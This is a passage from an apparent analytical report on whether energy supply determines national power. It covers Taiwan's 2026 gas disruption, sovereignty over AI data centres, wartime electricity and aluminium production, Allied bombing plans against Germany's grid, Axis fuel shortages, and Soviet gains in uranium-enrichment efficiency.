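The war with Iran soon tested this dependence by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the route for gas tankers from Qatar. In June Taiwan's state oil company, CPC, said that Qatari gas might start arriving again in early September if the strait reopened (Angel Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). Even on that schedule, Taiwan had to manage without Qatari gas for more than ten weeks after the announcement, several times as long as its storage would have lasted without deliveries from any country.

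Taiwan kept its power on, so it must have found other gas or burned other fuels. In late July supplies were stable and consumers had noticed little, although the government had begun preparing early for winter (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*).

But the disruption was expensive. In August the state power company, Taipower, expected its 2026 fuel bill to rise by more than NT$120 billion (US$3.77 billion), according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). The state absorbed much of the cost. Angel Liu's *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher* (2026) reports that in September the economy ministry postponed a decision on electricity prices, kept existing rates until the end of the year and asked for NT$71.1 billion in public money. The government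 had also proposed a US$19.8 billion package, with nearly 70% for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*.

Taiwan can pay these energy bills because advanced chips are worth far more than the energy used to make them. A country with plentiful electricity cannot easily take over the work, because TSMC's factories also depend on experienced engineers and specialised suppliers. Neither CNAS nor Patel blames Taiwan's electricity for the chip shortage of 2026.

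Pat Gelsinger, former head of the American chipmaker Intel, has warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the warning in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The events of 2026 partly support the ministry, because Taiwan lost one supplier but could still buy from others. A blockade, like the one that cut off Japan's oil in the Second World War, would stop deliveries from all of them, and Taiwan would then have days to replace half of its electricity. It could supply chip factories before homes and other industries, but that would only delay the problem if the blockade lasted.

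### Hosting compute and controlling it

A data centre adds to a country's AI power only to the extent that the country controls how the chips are used. Norway supplies the land and electricity for the data centre at Narvik. Nscale will probably own the chips, which will make up 60% to 80% of the cost, and Microsoft will use them. OpenAI plans to rent capacity there as Microsoft's customer. The local administration expects the site to create about 200 jobs.

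Norway's digitalisation minister said the site would serve "our national security", according to an opinion article in High North News. But the national government has little power over such projects, because developers need permits only from local authorities. A bill to let the government block data centres recently failed to win a majority in parliament.

Several governments can claim authority over the same building. International law lets a state regulate what happens within its borders (the territorial principle) and what its own companies do abroad (the nationality principle). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data stored in other countries. At Narvik, Norwegian law therefore applies to the site, British law to Nscale and American law to Microsoft.

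Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment and 56% of the investment in projects reported to involve AI. Companies from the host country operated projects accounting for only 11% of the total investment. The true figures could be quite different, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment and their data ends in 2024. Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

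Importing the chips usually also requires American consent, because American export controls cover Nvidia's best products. The Gulf states can build power stations without that consent, but they need it to fill a 5 GW campus with Nvidia chips.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country able to train and run military models at home keeps control of the models and their data, while one that relies on foreign providers could lose access in a crisis. Hosting a foreign company's data centre offers less protection. Norway's armed forces could rent capacity from Microsoft, but Microsoft would set the terms. In an emergency, the government might seize the data centre and use its chips to run models that anyone can download, but it would probably not get OpenAI's models or the updates they need to stay competitive.

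The host country still has some leverage, because it can tax a data centre, inspect it, require local partners, or threaten to cut off its power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a few per cent of the world's compute could give a country influence, as oil does for the members of OPEC. This comparison overstates the host's influence, because an oil producer usually owns the oil it exports, whereas a host may not own the compute on its territory.

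### What research on AI sovereignty says about energy

Research on AI sovereignty (how far a country controls its own AI) mostly treats energy as one input among several. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a causal model in which a country's AI power depends on its total computing capacity and the frontier AI models it can use. Computing capacity requires AI chips, electricity and water. New AI models also require data and skilled workers. If one input runs short, growth slows until the country invests in more of it, and some inputs take much longer to expand than others. The causal model is a diagram that has not yet been fitted to data, so it cannot show which input matters most.

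Clancy and Naugle propose two measures of sovereignty: the share of a country's AI computing that comes from its own resources, and the same share for the frontier models available to it. Norway would score close to zero on the second measure however many data centres it hosted. *Sovereign AI* (2025) sets a higher standard, which includes control of chip factories. Even the United States falls short of that standard, because it relies on Taiwan for chips.

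*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) gives energy a larger role. It distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run AI systems. Cruzes argues that power, cooling and networks now limit AI more than computing does, and that regions with clean energy, efficient cooling and good networks will gain a lasting advantage. He works for Ciena, which makes network equipment, though he wrote the paper independently. His argument explains why a country without power cannot host much AI, but not why the Nordic countries, which have all three advantages, host so little of the world's compute.

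### What so few countries can show

Cheap electricity is not enough to make a country an AI power, since Norway has it but has no frontier AI company. A country can also hold a vital position in AI while importing nearly all its energy, as Taiwan does.

These cases cannot show how much cheap power helps, because the countries also differ in wealth, alliances, climate, research and the companies they have. There are more of these differences than countries in the table. The United States, for example, has both fairly cheap electricity and most of the world's AI investment, so we can't tell how much each contributed to its success. A broader comparison of countries by Haag found a slight tendency for firms to use AI less where energy costs more. But it measured AI use, and a country can use a lot of AI that runs elsewhere.

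It is also early to judge countries whose largest data centres are unfinished, but forecasts for Europe suggest that the cheapest power will not attract the most computing. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, most of it in the Nordic countries, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. By 2031, if developers build most of what they have announced, France will have 37% of Europe's total. Norway will have 9%, the same as Germany, where data centres take longer to build than in any other country in the Carnegie model.

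## Did electricity limit weapons production in the two world wars?

Electricity shortages limited production of some war materials in both world wars, but most shortages were regional, and new power stations often came too late to help. Germany came closest to a national shortage, but its arms output kept rising until late summer 1944, and the collapse that followed began on the railways.

### The American shortage of 1917 and 1918

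When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the factories most exposed to a power shortage were those that used electricity to make materials, not just to run machines. Many of these were at Niagara Falls. Makers of aluminium and of carborundum, an abrasive for cutting tools, had moved there early for the cheap hydropower, according to Financial History (2024). Abrasives, calcium carbide, white phosphorus and the alloys that harden steel, all made mainly in electric furnaces, ran short during the war.

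Cyanamide, a chemical used in both fertiliser and explosives, took a lot of power to make. *The Story Of The Taking Of Food Part 3* describes a plant on the Canadian side of Niagara that used about 30,000 horsepower day and night and could make 64,000 tons a year. That is about 22 megawatts, or 3,000 kilowatt-hours per ton. Germany raised its output from 30,000 tons a year at the start of the First World War to 600,000 in 1916. At the Canadian plant's rate, making 600,000 tons a year would have taken more than 200 megawatts of continuous power.

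At Niagara, government permits limited how much water each power company could draw from the river. The two main companies on the American side could take 8,600 and 6,500 cubic feet a second. Shepard, in *General Engineering Problems Involved in the Development*, recalls that war industries soon needed so much power that the War Department issued extra permits. The department then suggested that the companies merge to pool their water rights. In May 1918 it ordered the merged company to build a 100,000-horsepower (75-megawatt) extension, according to *Niagara Falls 100.000-Hp. Development*. The armistice came six months later, so the extension can have done little for the war effort.

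The War Industries Board set priorities for American factories. Its chairman, Bernard Baruch, wrote that the country could not make enough aluminium for itself, its allies and civilian use. In a passage quoted on the history site HistClo, he says the board mainly controlled prices and distribution, but also helped the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) get more electricity. The board often had to negotiate with industry, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war.

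Away from the waterfalls, the scarce input was often coal, and a new power station would not have helped a city whose existing stations could not get enough of it. The United States was short of about 50 million tons of bituminous coal in 1917, according to IEEE's *Daylight Saving Time in World War I and the Electrical Industry*. In January 1918 the federal fuel administrator ordered most factories east of the Mississippi to close for five days because jammed railways could not deliver coal that had already been mined. In March Congress introduced daylight saving time to reduce demand.

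Congress did not take up the power shortage directly until near the end of the war. The *Emergency power bill* (1918) would have paid for "better utilization of existing sources" of power and for new ones. Its hearings ended on 17 September, less than two months before the armistice. Permits, mergers and bills show that officials believed power was scarce, but they are weaker evidence than a count of the shells or aircraft that the country failed to make. Electricity probably limited output at Niagara, but for most other factories, coal and railways were at least as serious a problem.

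### Muscle Shoals

The largest wartime power project produced no electricity until long after the war. Making explosives required nitrates, which the United States imported from Chile, and officials feared that German submarines would cut the route. The National Defense Act of 1916 therefore authorised two nitrate plants and a hydroelectric dam to power them. Government engineers chose Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River in Alabama, which they had rated in surveys as the best undeveloped water power site east of the Rocky Mountains.

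The Army's engineers began the dam, later named Wilson Dam, in 1918 and finished it in 1924, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Wilson Dam and Reservoir*. Its first generator started in 1925, nine years after the Act. The United States used Chilean nitrate during the war instead.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that later took over the site, calls it a stranded asset worth $130 million. Henry Ford offered $5 million for the nitrate plants and the dam's power. Congress argued over the property for years, while the government sold some of the electricity to a local utility and left the nitrate plants idle. In 1933 Congress created the TVA, which then built more dams along the river.

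Muscle Shoals was therefore no use in the First World War, for which the government built it, but it did help in the Second. By the start of that war the TVA had added six dams to the system, and it reserved enough power to run the larger nitrate plant at full output. The shortage in the first war had also convinced many engineers that utilities should connect their networks. *A Superpower System for the Region Between Boston and Washington* (Murray, 1921) set out a plan for the north-east. In September 1942 the Labor Department issued a history of the shortage, Winegarden's *Electric power in wartime, 1917-18* (1942).

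### Why aluminium needs so much electricity

Most First World War aircraft were made of wood and canvas. By the Second World War most military aircraft were made of aluminium, which people sometimes call "congealed electricity" because smelting it takes so much electricity.

Smelters make aluminium from alumina, a compound of aluminium and oxygen that comes from bauxite ore. The two elements are bonded too strongly for an ordinary furnace to separate them cheaply, so the smelter dissolves the alumina in molten salt and passes a direct current through it, which deposits liquid aluminium at the bottom. Each aluminium atom needs three electrons, so the chemistry sets a minimum charge that better plant design cannot reduce. A kilogram of aluminium contains about 37 moles of atoms, and a mole of electrons carries 96,500 coulombs, so the minimum is about 10.7 million coulombs per kilogram.

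> charge per kilogram = 37 × 3 × 96,500 coulombs ≈ 10.7 million coulombs ≈ 2,980 ampere-hours

The energy is the charge multiplied by the voltage. Suppose a wartime cell ran at 5.5 volts and lost 15% of its current to side reactions:

> electricity per kilogram = 2,980 ampere-hours × 5.5 volts ÷ 0.85 ≈ 19 kilowatt-hours

Small losses elsewhere in the plant bring this to about 20 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, American production of new aluminium would have used the following amounts of electricity:

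| Year | Aluminium produced (tonnes, approximate) | Electricity used |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 148,000 | 3.0 TWh |
| 1940 | 187,000 | 3.7 TWh |
| 1941 | 280,000 | 5.6 TWh |
| 1942 | 473,000 | 9.5 TWh |
| 1943 | 835,000 | 16.7 TWh |
| 1944 | 704,000 | 14.1 TWh |

A B-17, one of the main American heavy bombers, weighed about 16 tonnes empty. If building one took 15 tonnes of new aluminium, including the metal cut away, smelting that aluminium took about 300,000 kilowatt-hours. One of the large generators at Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State, rated at 108 megawatts, could produce that much electricity in under three hours.

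American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, most of them much smaller than a B-17. Even if all the aluminium smelted that year had gone into aircraft, smelting it would have used 5% of the country's electricity. The United States generated 279.5 TWh in 1944, up from 161.3 TWh in 1939, according to Albion Alumni's *Electrical Power*. Aluminium accounted for less than a tenth of that increase. The country could easily generate enough electricity for the smelters, but they needed it at a few sites, day and night.

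### How the rivers supplied the smelters

By February 1941 the government had admitted a severe aluminium shortage, and it set a target of 423,000 tons a year, according to Montana Aluminum's *Timeline II The War Years*. Production passed the target in 1942. Relief came much faster than at Muscle Shoals because the main dams were already built or well under way.

Builders had started Grand Coulee Dam in 1933 as a Depression public works project. In 1937 the government created an agency to sell power from Grand Coulee and from Bonneville Dam, further down the Columbia River, according to the Bonneville Power Administration's *Corridors of Power*. When war came, the dam builders postponed irrigation work and rushed to install generators for the aluminium plants, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Grand Coulee Dam "The Power of Water"*. Montana Aluminum reports that the government spent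 $2 billion to raise the capacity of the Columbia's dams sixfold.

Aluminium smelters were built where electricity was available. Time magazine reported during the war that five large plants had opened in the region in less than four years and were making 30% of the country's newly smelted aluminium. Alcoa owned one, ran two for the government, and supplied the other two with alumina from its plant in Mobile, Alabama. Shipping this raw material across the continent was evidently easier than finding the electricity closer to Mobile. Aluminium was also a main reason the TVA sped up its dam building in Tennessee in 1940 and 1941.

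Grand Coulee alone probably powered the aluminium in less than a third of American wartime aircraft, although the Northwest Power and Conservation Council repeats a popular estimate of about a third. All five north-western smelters together made 30% of the country's aluminium, and they also drew on Bonneville Dam. The estimate could be right only if aircraft builders bought an unusually large share of their aluminium from the region. Boeing, which built bombers in Seattle, did buy much of its metal there.

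Albion Alumni states that American power supply grew so fast that the government never had to ration electricity. That may be true of the country as a whole, but some regions came close to rationing. In the summer of 1941 the south-east had an "acute power shortage", according to CQ Researcher, and several states moved their clocks forward at President Roosevelt's request to save electricity. Florida's governor refused because his state's power stations were running far below capacity. The Pittsburgh Press' *President may seek daylight savings law* (1941) reported that Roosevelt was also considering the change for the whole country.

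In the American north-west, war industries used so much power that by 1943 the Bonneville agency had settled on plans for two more storage dams. These would hold back water so that power stations downstream could run all year (Washington State University's *Impact of World War II*). Canada also shifted towards hydropower during the war, though not smoothly (*World War as a Factor in Energy Transitions*).

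New power plants also competed with weapons for metal and workers. In 1942 the War Production Board asked utilities in southern California to run their systems as one. By sharing reserves, they could postpone 715 megawatts of new generating capacity and still supply the war factories. Copper was so scarce that engineers at the smelter in Troutdale, Oregon, used silver-plated fittings to conduct electricity, as Oregon Encyclopedia's *Troutdale Aluminum Plant* describes.

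A shortage of aluminium limited aircraft production in 1941, and making more aluminium required both smelters and electricity. Aluminium output fell in 1944 because the country had more than it needed, not because the smelters lacked electricity.

The clearest case of a power shortage cutting American aluminium production came during the Korean War. By then the north-west made almost half of the country's aluminium. When the Columbia River fell to its lowest level in 20 years, the three big producers had to cut their output in the region by as much as 10%, according to Time's *Short Circuit*. The official in charge of rearmament asked them to plan to move some plants to places with more power.

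### Germany's overloaded grid

Germany had much less spare power than the United States. The best evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a government team of more than a thousand people who followed the Allied armies into Germany, collected factory records and questioned officials. They found that the power supply was precarious from the start of the war and became more so. Secret minutes show that German planners worried that the Allies would discover how vulnerable it was.

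Germany had little spare generating capacity in 1944, according to figures in *The German Electric Power Complex as a Target System* by Haywood Hansell, an American general who had helped to plan the bombing campaign. It had 22 GW of capacity on paper, but the most it ever drew was about 16 GW. Much of the rest was unavailable, partly because operators could no longer shut down boilers and turbines for maintenance. The government cut supplies to civilians first, and by 1944 it was giving many vital industries 30% less power than they needed.

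Germany had expected a short war and did little to add generating capacity at first. In 1941 it began ten large power stations but finished none of them before the war ended. Extensions to existing stations added about 0.9 GW a year from 1942 to 1944, or roughly 4% of total capacity.

Even so, electricity does not seem to have determined German arms output. The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942, and the Survey credits most of the growth in arms production to better management. It also found that much of German industry worked only one shift a day and that few women had joined the workforce. A second shift would have used power stations at night, when demand was lower, so the power shortage was probably worst in the daytime and partly due to a shortage of workers.

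The 30% figure also needs caution because it compares what factories received with what they were said to need, and managers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for too much. German officials also regarded steel as a bottleneck, but the Survey blamed much of that problem on poor allocation and hoarding by firms. Firms could not hoard electricity as they did steel, but they could still exaggerate how much they needed.

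### Why the Allies left the power stations alone

American planners had intended to bomb the German power system. *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, a 1942 air plan, targeted generating stations in five areas and the transformer stations that could bring in power from outside each area. It predicted that destroying all these targets would shut down electricity across Germany.

The Allies debated the idea at length but made only isolated raids. One reason, according to the Survey, was a mistaken belief that the German grid was so well connected that engineers could replace power lost in one area with power from another. Germany's chief grid controller told the Survey that neighbouring districts could exchange only about 10% of the larger district's capacity.

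Bombing a power station would have removed its output and also reduced how much power long transmission lines could bring in to replace it. These lines work only if the voltage at the receiving end stays close to normal, and the generators there help to maintain it. If the voltage falls below about 80% to 85% of normal, the whole system can suddenly collapse and damage the machines connected to it.

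The Survey calculated that destroying five large stations would have removed 1.8 GW, or 8% of German capacity, and that destroying the 45 stations of at least 100 MW would have removed about 8 GW. The Survey puts the larger loss at almost 40% of the total. Hansell puts it at nearly two-thirds because he counts only the 13.3 GW connected to the national grid and leaves out stations that served individual factories, the railways and other separate users.

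The Survey concluded that sustained attacks on power stations and substations "would have had serious effects on Germany's war production". Hansell reports its verdict as "catastrophic", which is stronger than the "serious" in the Survey's summary report.

### Could the bombers have done it?

Hansell argues that bombing could have crippled Germany's electricity supply before the invasion of France in June 1944. He draws on a German engineer's report from February 1944, which warned that cutting the links between districts and then bombing 56 generating stations could eliminate two-thirds of the country's power production. Hansell adds nine transformer and switching stations, for a total of 65 targets. He assigns 108 bombers to each target and allows for a second raid on half of them. The campaign would have taken about 35,000 tons of bombs, or 48,000 by a more cautious calculation. American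 strategic bombers dropped 198,000 tons between March and May 1944.

His estimate depends on how many bombs hit. A typical site was about 1,000 feet square, and by the Survey's damage figures, 20 hits with 1,100-pound bombs would close it for 6 to 18 months. Hansell assumes that 15% of the bombs would land inside the square. The Survey found lower accuracy over the whole war, with only about 20% of bombs falling within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, a circle more than three times as large as the square. If those bombs were spread evenly over the circle, the two assumptions give:

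> bombs dropped on each site = 6 formations × 108 bombs = 648
>
> hits at Hansell's accuracy = 648 × 15% ≈ 97
>
> hits at the Survey's average accuracy = 648 × 20% ÷ 3.14 ≈ 41

Both results are well above 20, so average accuracy would have been good enough. Cloud was the larger risk because it could make a whole raid miss. Hansell allows for this by repeating half the attacks, but that may be too few repeats for the bad weather of early 1944.

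Germany might have found a way round the damage, as it did when the Allies bombed its ball-bearing factories. The Allies had also expected great results from those attacks, but the Germans spread out production, redesigned equipment and used up their stocks, and the Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. This finding also weakens one piece of German testimony in Hansell's favour. In a post-war interrogation reproduced in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), a German witness said that attacks on power stations could have left the country defenceless, but he said the same about ball bearings.

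The loss of power stations would have been harder to work around. Germany could not stockpile electricity or move large boiler houses into forests, and it had no spares for the heavy equipment, much of which manufacturers had built for a single site. Hansell therefore argues persuasively that a determined attack would have cut war production severely. His claim that it could have happened before the invasion is weaker, because he concedes that General Eisenhower, who wanted the bombers to attack French railways, would probably have refused.

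### Coal and the railways

Historians of the German collapse give more weight to transport. *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945* (Mierzejewski, 2007) traces the collapse through the national railway and describes an industrial economy that depended to an extraordinary degree on timely deliveries. The Survey also calls the attack on transport "the decisive blow". German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in one week of August 1944 and 214,000 in one week of March 1945.

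Those attacks also threatened the power supply, because coal-burning stations made up 79% of the capacity on the national grid. In early 1945 the railways were seizing coal shipments to fuel their own locomotives. Bombs aimed at other targets also damaged electrical equipment. Raids on the Ruhr, the main steel region, cut steel output by 80% in the second half of 1944. The Survey found that they did this mainly by breaking electricity, gas, water and transport links, and that most of the furnaces survived.

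The sources differ on when the power system failed. The Survey says heavy raids on cities from autumn 1944 "substantially impaired" it. Noest (1947), an engineer at New York's electricity company, describes a slow decline through the war and an almost complete collapse only in the last month. If Noest's dates are right, most of German industry had stopped before the grid did.

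## When has an energy shortage decided a contest, and when was it got round?

A lack of energy helped defeat Japan and Germany in the Second World War, when their enemies cut off fuel they could not replace in time. The Soviet Union during the Cold War and Japan in the 1970s also had energy problems, but they had years to adjust. The Soviet Union learned to enrich uranium with far less electricity, and Japan closed its aluminium smelters and imported the metal.

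| | What was scarce | Substitute | What it cost | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941–45 | Oil | Captured oilfields; synthetic fuel, which failed | War with the United States and Britain | Months to capture the oilfields; tanker losses later cut them off |
| Germany, 1939–45 | Oil, above all aviation fuel | Fuel made from coal | Several times the price of imported oil | 18 years from the laboratory to 14 working plants |
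| Soviet Union, 1950s–1980s | Electricity for enriching uranium | Centrifuges | Decades of research and rebuilding | About 12 years from the key design to the first large plant |
| Japan, 1973–87 | Cheap electricity for smelting | Imported aluminium | Nearly the whole smelting industry | About ten years |

### Japan's oil

Japan imported about 90% of its oil, mostly from the United States. In July 1941 the United States and Britain imposed an economic embargo in response to Japan's expansion in Asia. At the end of that year Japan had 43 million barrels of oil and oil products in storage, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946).

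Estimates of how long Japan's oil stock would last are rough. The history site HistClo, in *World War II -- Japan strategic concepts oil petroleum*, cites needs of at least 18 million barrels for the navy and 6 million for the army. If those are annual amounts, the stock would have lasted 21 months, with none for civilians. American air planners, in *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, expected it to last at least a year.

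The embargo therefore gave Japan's leaders a deadline. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the navy was gravely concerned about its shrinking oil supply, and that by mid-October 1941 the leadership was in effect committed to war. Japan planned to seize Malaya and the Dutch East Indies within months, ship their oil, bauxite and rubber home, and hold a defensive line until the Americans grew tired of fighting. But Japan also had motives other than oil. It had been turning its economy towards war since 1928, and it might have got American oil back by withdrawing from China. The embargo explains the timing of Japan's attack in December 1941 better than it explains Japan's expansion.

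Japan captured the oilfields by the spring of 1942, as planned, but it still had to carry the oil home by sea. Over the whole war it had about 10.1 million tons of merchant shipping, including ships it built or captured, and lost the use of 8.9 million. Submarines caused just over half of that loss. Convoys protected some ships, but convoys and longer routes together cut the freight each ship moved by 43% in the closing months of the war. Oil imports from the south began to fall in August 1943 and had stopped by April 1945.

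Japan ran short of tankers before it ran short of refineries, and most of the refineries that American aircraft later bombed had already run out of oil. American planners had expected Japan to have plenty of crude oil but too few refineries.

Japan's navy had too few tankers of its own to refuel its warships far from port, which contributed to its defeat in two crucial battles in 1944. In 1941 an average front-line Japanese pilot had 500 to 800 hours of flying experience, but when stocks of aviation fuel fell below 1.5 million barrels, Japan cut pilot training drastically and flew fewer combat missions. Its factories were building more aircraft than ever, with 2,572 in September 1944 compared with about 700 a month in the summer of 1942. By the end of the war the few surviving warships had no fuel, and their crews used them as anti-aircraft platforms.

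The oil shortage probably affected how soon Japan lost more than whether it lost. Japan's economy had about a tenth of the American economy's potential, and its navy lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in June 1942, more than a year before oil imports began to fall. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Japan was doomed once its opening attacks failed to bring peace. The blockade also cut off iron ore, coking coal and bauxite, so the effect of losing oil is hard to separate from the effect of losing the others. Japan did not run short of electricity. In July 1945 it used about half as much as at its 1944 peak because damaged and idle factories needed less.

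### Germany's fuel from coal

Germany had little oil but plenty of coal, and by 1923 its chemists had found two ways to turn coal into liquid fuel. Hydrogenation treats coal or tar with hydrogen at 400 to 600°C and 200 to 700 times atmospheric pressure. The Fischer-Tropsch process uses steam to break coal down into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which then combine over a catalyst into synthetic crude oil. Only hydrogenation could produce aviation fuel, so the Nazi government favoured it.

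*Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978) reports that imported oil was several times cheaper than synthetic fuel. The German government kept the synthetic fuel industry going with high tariffs and guaranteed prices, and it forced coal companies to pay for new plants. A 1936 plan included ten hydrogenation plants at a cost of 1.15 billion Reichsmarks and was meant to raise domestic fuel production from 1.4 million tonnes to 4.3 million by 1940. Steel and workers ran short. The government lowered the target by 15% in 1938, but production still fell about 5% short of the lower target.

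When the Second World War began, Germany had 14 plants that together could make about 1.5 million tonnes of oil products a year from coal. In 1941 it produced 4.1 million tonnes this way, though that total probably includes by-products of making coke. That was about a third of all the oil available to Germany and its European allies. Romania's oilfields supplied 5.5 million tonnes. Germany also tried to capture the Soviet oilfields around Baku, but its army never reached them.

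Germany stretched this supply by rationing. Civilians used about 200,000 tonnes of petrol a month before the war, 71,000 in the spring of 1940 and less than 24,000 in 1944. By then about 86,000 vehicles in Germany ran on gas made on board, mostly from wood or peat. Stocks of the main fuels rose from less than 800,000 tonnes at the end of 1941 to almost 1.4 million in April 1944. Germany thus managed to fight a mechanised war under blockade for more than four years.

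On 12 May 1944 American bombers began a sustained attack on Germany's hydrogenation plants. By September, output of oil products had fallen by more than 90%, according to the Air University History Office's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production*. The bombing survey's report on Germany shows that synthetic-fuel plants' output of aviation fuel fell even more, from 175,000 tonnes in April to 5,000 in September.

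This was more sudden than annual figures suggest. Production of aviation fuel fell from 1.9 million tonnes in 1943 to 1.1 million in 1944, according to *Yearly Production and Consumption* on Panzerworld, an enthusiast's site. The air force used 1.4 million tonnes in 1944, and its stocks fell by two-thirds.

Krammer says the German air force was left with a tenth of its minimum fuel requirement. It had to cut pilot training, and with fewer fighters in the air, Allied bombers could reach the remaining fuel plants more easily. Germany's record aircraft production in 1944 was therefore of limited use. The army was also so short of fuel that in October the armaments minister, Albert Speer, came across a column of 150 lorries, each pulled by four oxen.

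Krammer blames the collapse mainly on broken transport, because post-war estimates put the permanent loss of production capacity at only 13%. But output can fall much further than that while damaged plants await repair. His explanation also fits the first months poorly, because fuel output had collapsed by September 1944, before the German railways suffered their worst losses. Broken transport better explains the final winter, when existing fuel could not reach the front.

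Making fuel from coal protected Germany from a naval blockade, but it concentrated aviation fuel production in a few large plants within range of Allied bombers. As with Japan, the shortage hastened a defeat that was already likely, since Germany had been retreating in the east for more than a year.

### The Royal Navy's change to oil

Bazilian and Matisek compare the military's growing need for electricity to the Royal Navy's switch from British coal to imported oil for its new warships before the First World War. Winston Churchill, who led the switch as the minister in charge of the navy, ordered a class of fast battleships in 1912 that burned only oil. A tonne of oil holds at least a third more energy than a tonne of good coal, and oil-burning ships were faster, needed fewer stokers and could refuel at sea.

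Britain mined almost 290 million tons of coal a year at the time but produced hardly any oil. To secure a supply, the government bought a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1914. Even so, German submarines sank so many tankers in 1917 that the navy had to limit the speed of its ships to save fuel.

The comparison supports Bazilian and Matisek's point that armed forces need to secure the energy their new equipment depends on, but not the wider idea that national power follows from how much energy a country produces. Britain switched its warships from coal, which it had in abundance, to imported oil because they could do more with each tonne of oil. In AI, the closest equivalent would be to import efficient chips instead of running inefficient ones on plentiful local electricity.

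Oil is also easier to cut off than electricity. Britain's oil came by sea from a few places, whereas a country can make electricity from coal, gas, rivers, uranium, wind or sunlight. Individual power stations or lines may still be vulnerable, but that is a local problem with little effect on a country's total supply.

### Enriching uranium with less electricity

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible. Enrichment plants raise that share to about 90% for weapons. They use uranium hexafluoride, which turns easily into a gas. Fluorine has only one stable isotope, so any difference in weight between the molecules comes from the uranium. That difference is less than 1%, which makes enrichment laborious.

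The first large plants used gaseous diffusion. Compressors push the gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each barrier separates the isotopes so little that a plant needs thousands of stages, and the compressors at every stage use electricity. A gas centrifuge spins the gas in a tube at very high speed, so the heavier molecules gather near the wall. It separates the isotopes more at each stage and needs much less pumping.

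The best-known claim about the electricity used to enrich uranium is wrong. Kenneth Nichols, a senior army engineer on the American atomic bomb project, wrote that the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, consumed one-seventh of the country's electricity. The claim still appears on a sign described in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed found from the records that Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, its busiest month of the war. The country generated about 22.7 billion in an average month, so the true share was 0.9%. Reed suspects that Nichols compared Oak Ridge with the capacity of the Tennessee Valley Authority alone, which would give about one-eighth. Most of the power went to a plant that sorted the isotopes with electromagnets, not to diffusion.

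Enrichment became a major user of electricity only in the 1950s, when the United States expanded Oak Ridge and built more diffusion plants in Kentucky and Ohio. American atomic plants used 3.8 TWh in 1950 and 60.7 TWh in 1956, according to the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*. The 1956 figure was 8.8% of the national total, a larger share than all American data centres use today.

The United States met this demand by building power stations. Fifteen private companies jointly built two of them, which had a combined capacity of 2.2 GW and were both running by 1956. Time reported that 1.8 GW would go to making uranium-235. The share fell to 1.2% by 1970, because the country had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and total electricity use kept growing.

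The Soviet Union generated only about a third as much electricity as the United States in 1960. It too began by enriching uranium through diffusion, at four large plants built between 1949 and 1963, according to Podvig (2011), *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*. But Soviet and German scientists had been working on centrifuges since the late 1940s. The crucial design came in 1952, a pilot plant followed in 1957, and the first large centrifuge plant was complete by the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union then replaced its diffusion equipment in stages, finishing in the early 1990s.

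Diffusion uses up to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment, according to World Nuclear University (2025). The American plants used close to that much, needing about 6 GW to produce 17.2 million SWU a year at full capacity. The Soviet switch from diffusion to centrifuges cut total electricity use about tenfold while capacity doubled or tripled, according to Bukharin (2004) in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*.

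> fall in electricity per unit = 10 × (2 to 3) = 20 to 30 times
>
> electricity per unit = 3,000 kWh ÷ (20 to 30) = 100 to 150 kWh

A Soviet export official gave the same range of 20 to 30 times in 1989, according to *Soviet centrifuge enrichment*. He was trying to sell enriched uranium abroad, and both figures may come from the same Soviet data. But the claim is believable, because modern centrifuges use only about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit.

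Podvig's estimates imply that a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium took about 211 units. He allows 20 kilograms for a warhead, which gives the following comparison:

| | Gaseous diffusion | Soviet centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | up to 3,000 kWh | 100–150 kWh |
| Electricity for the uranium in one warhead | 13 million kWh | 0.4–0.6 million kWh |
| Electricity for 20 million SWU a year | 60 TWh | 2–3 TWh |

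By the late 1980s, the Soviet Union could produce roughly twenty million units of enrichment a year. With diffusion, that much enrichment would have taken a fifth of all the electricity the country generated in 1960. Centrifuges produced about 70% of all Soviet enrichment up to 1988, and Podvig estimates that the country had by then made about 1,250 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, almost twice the American total.

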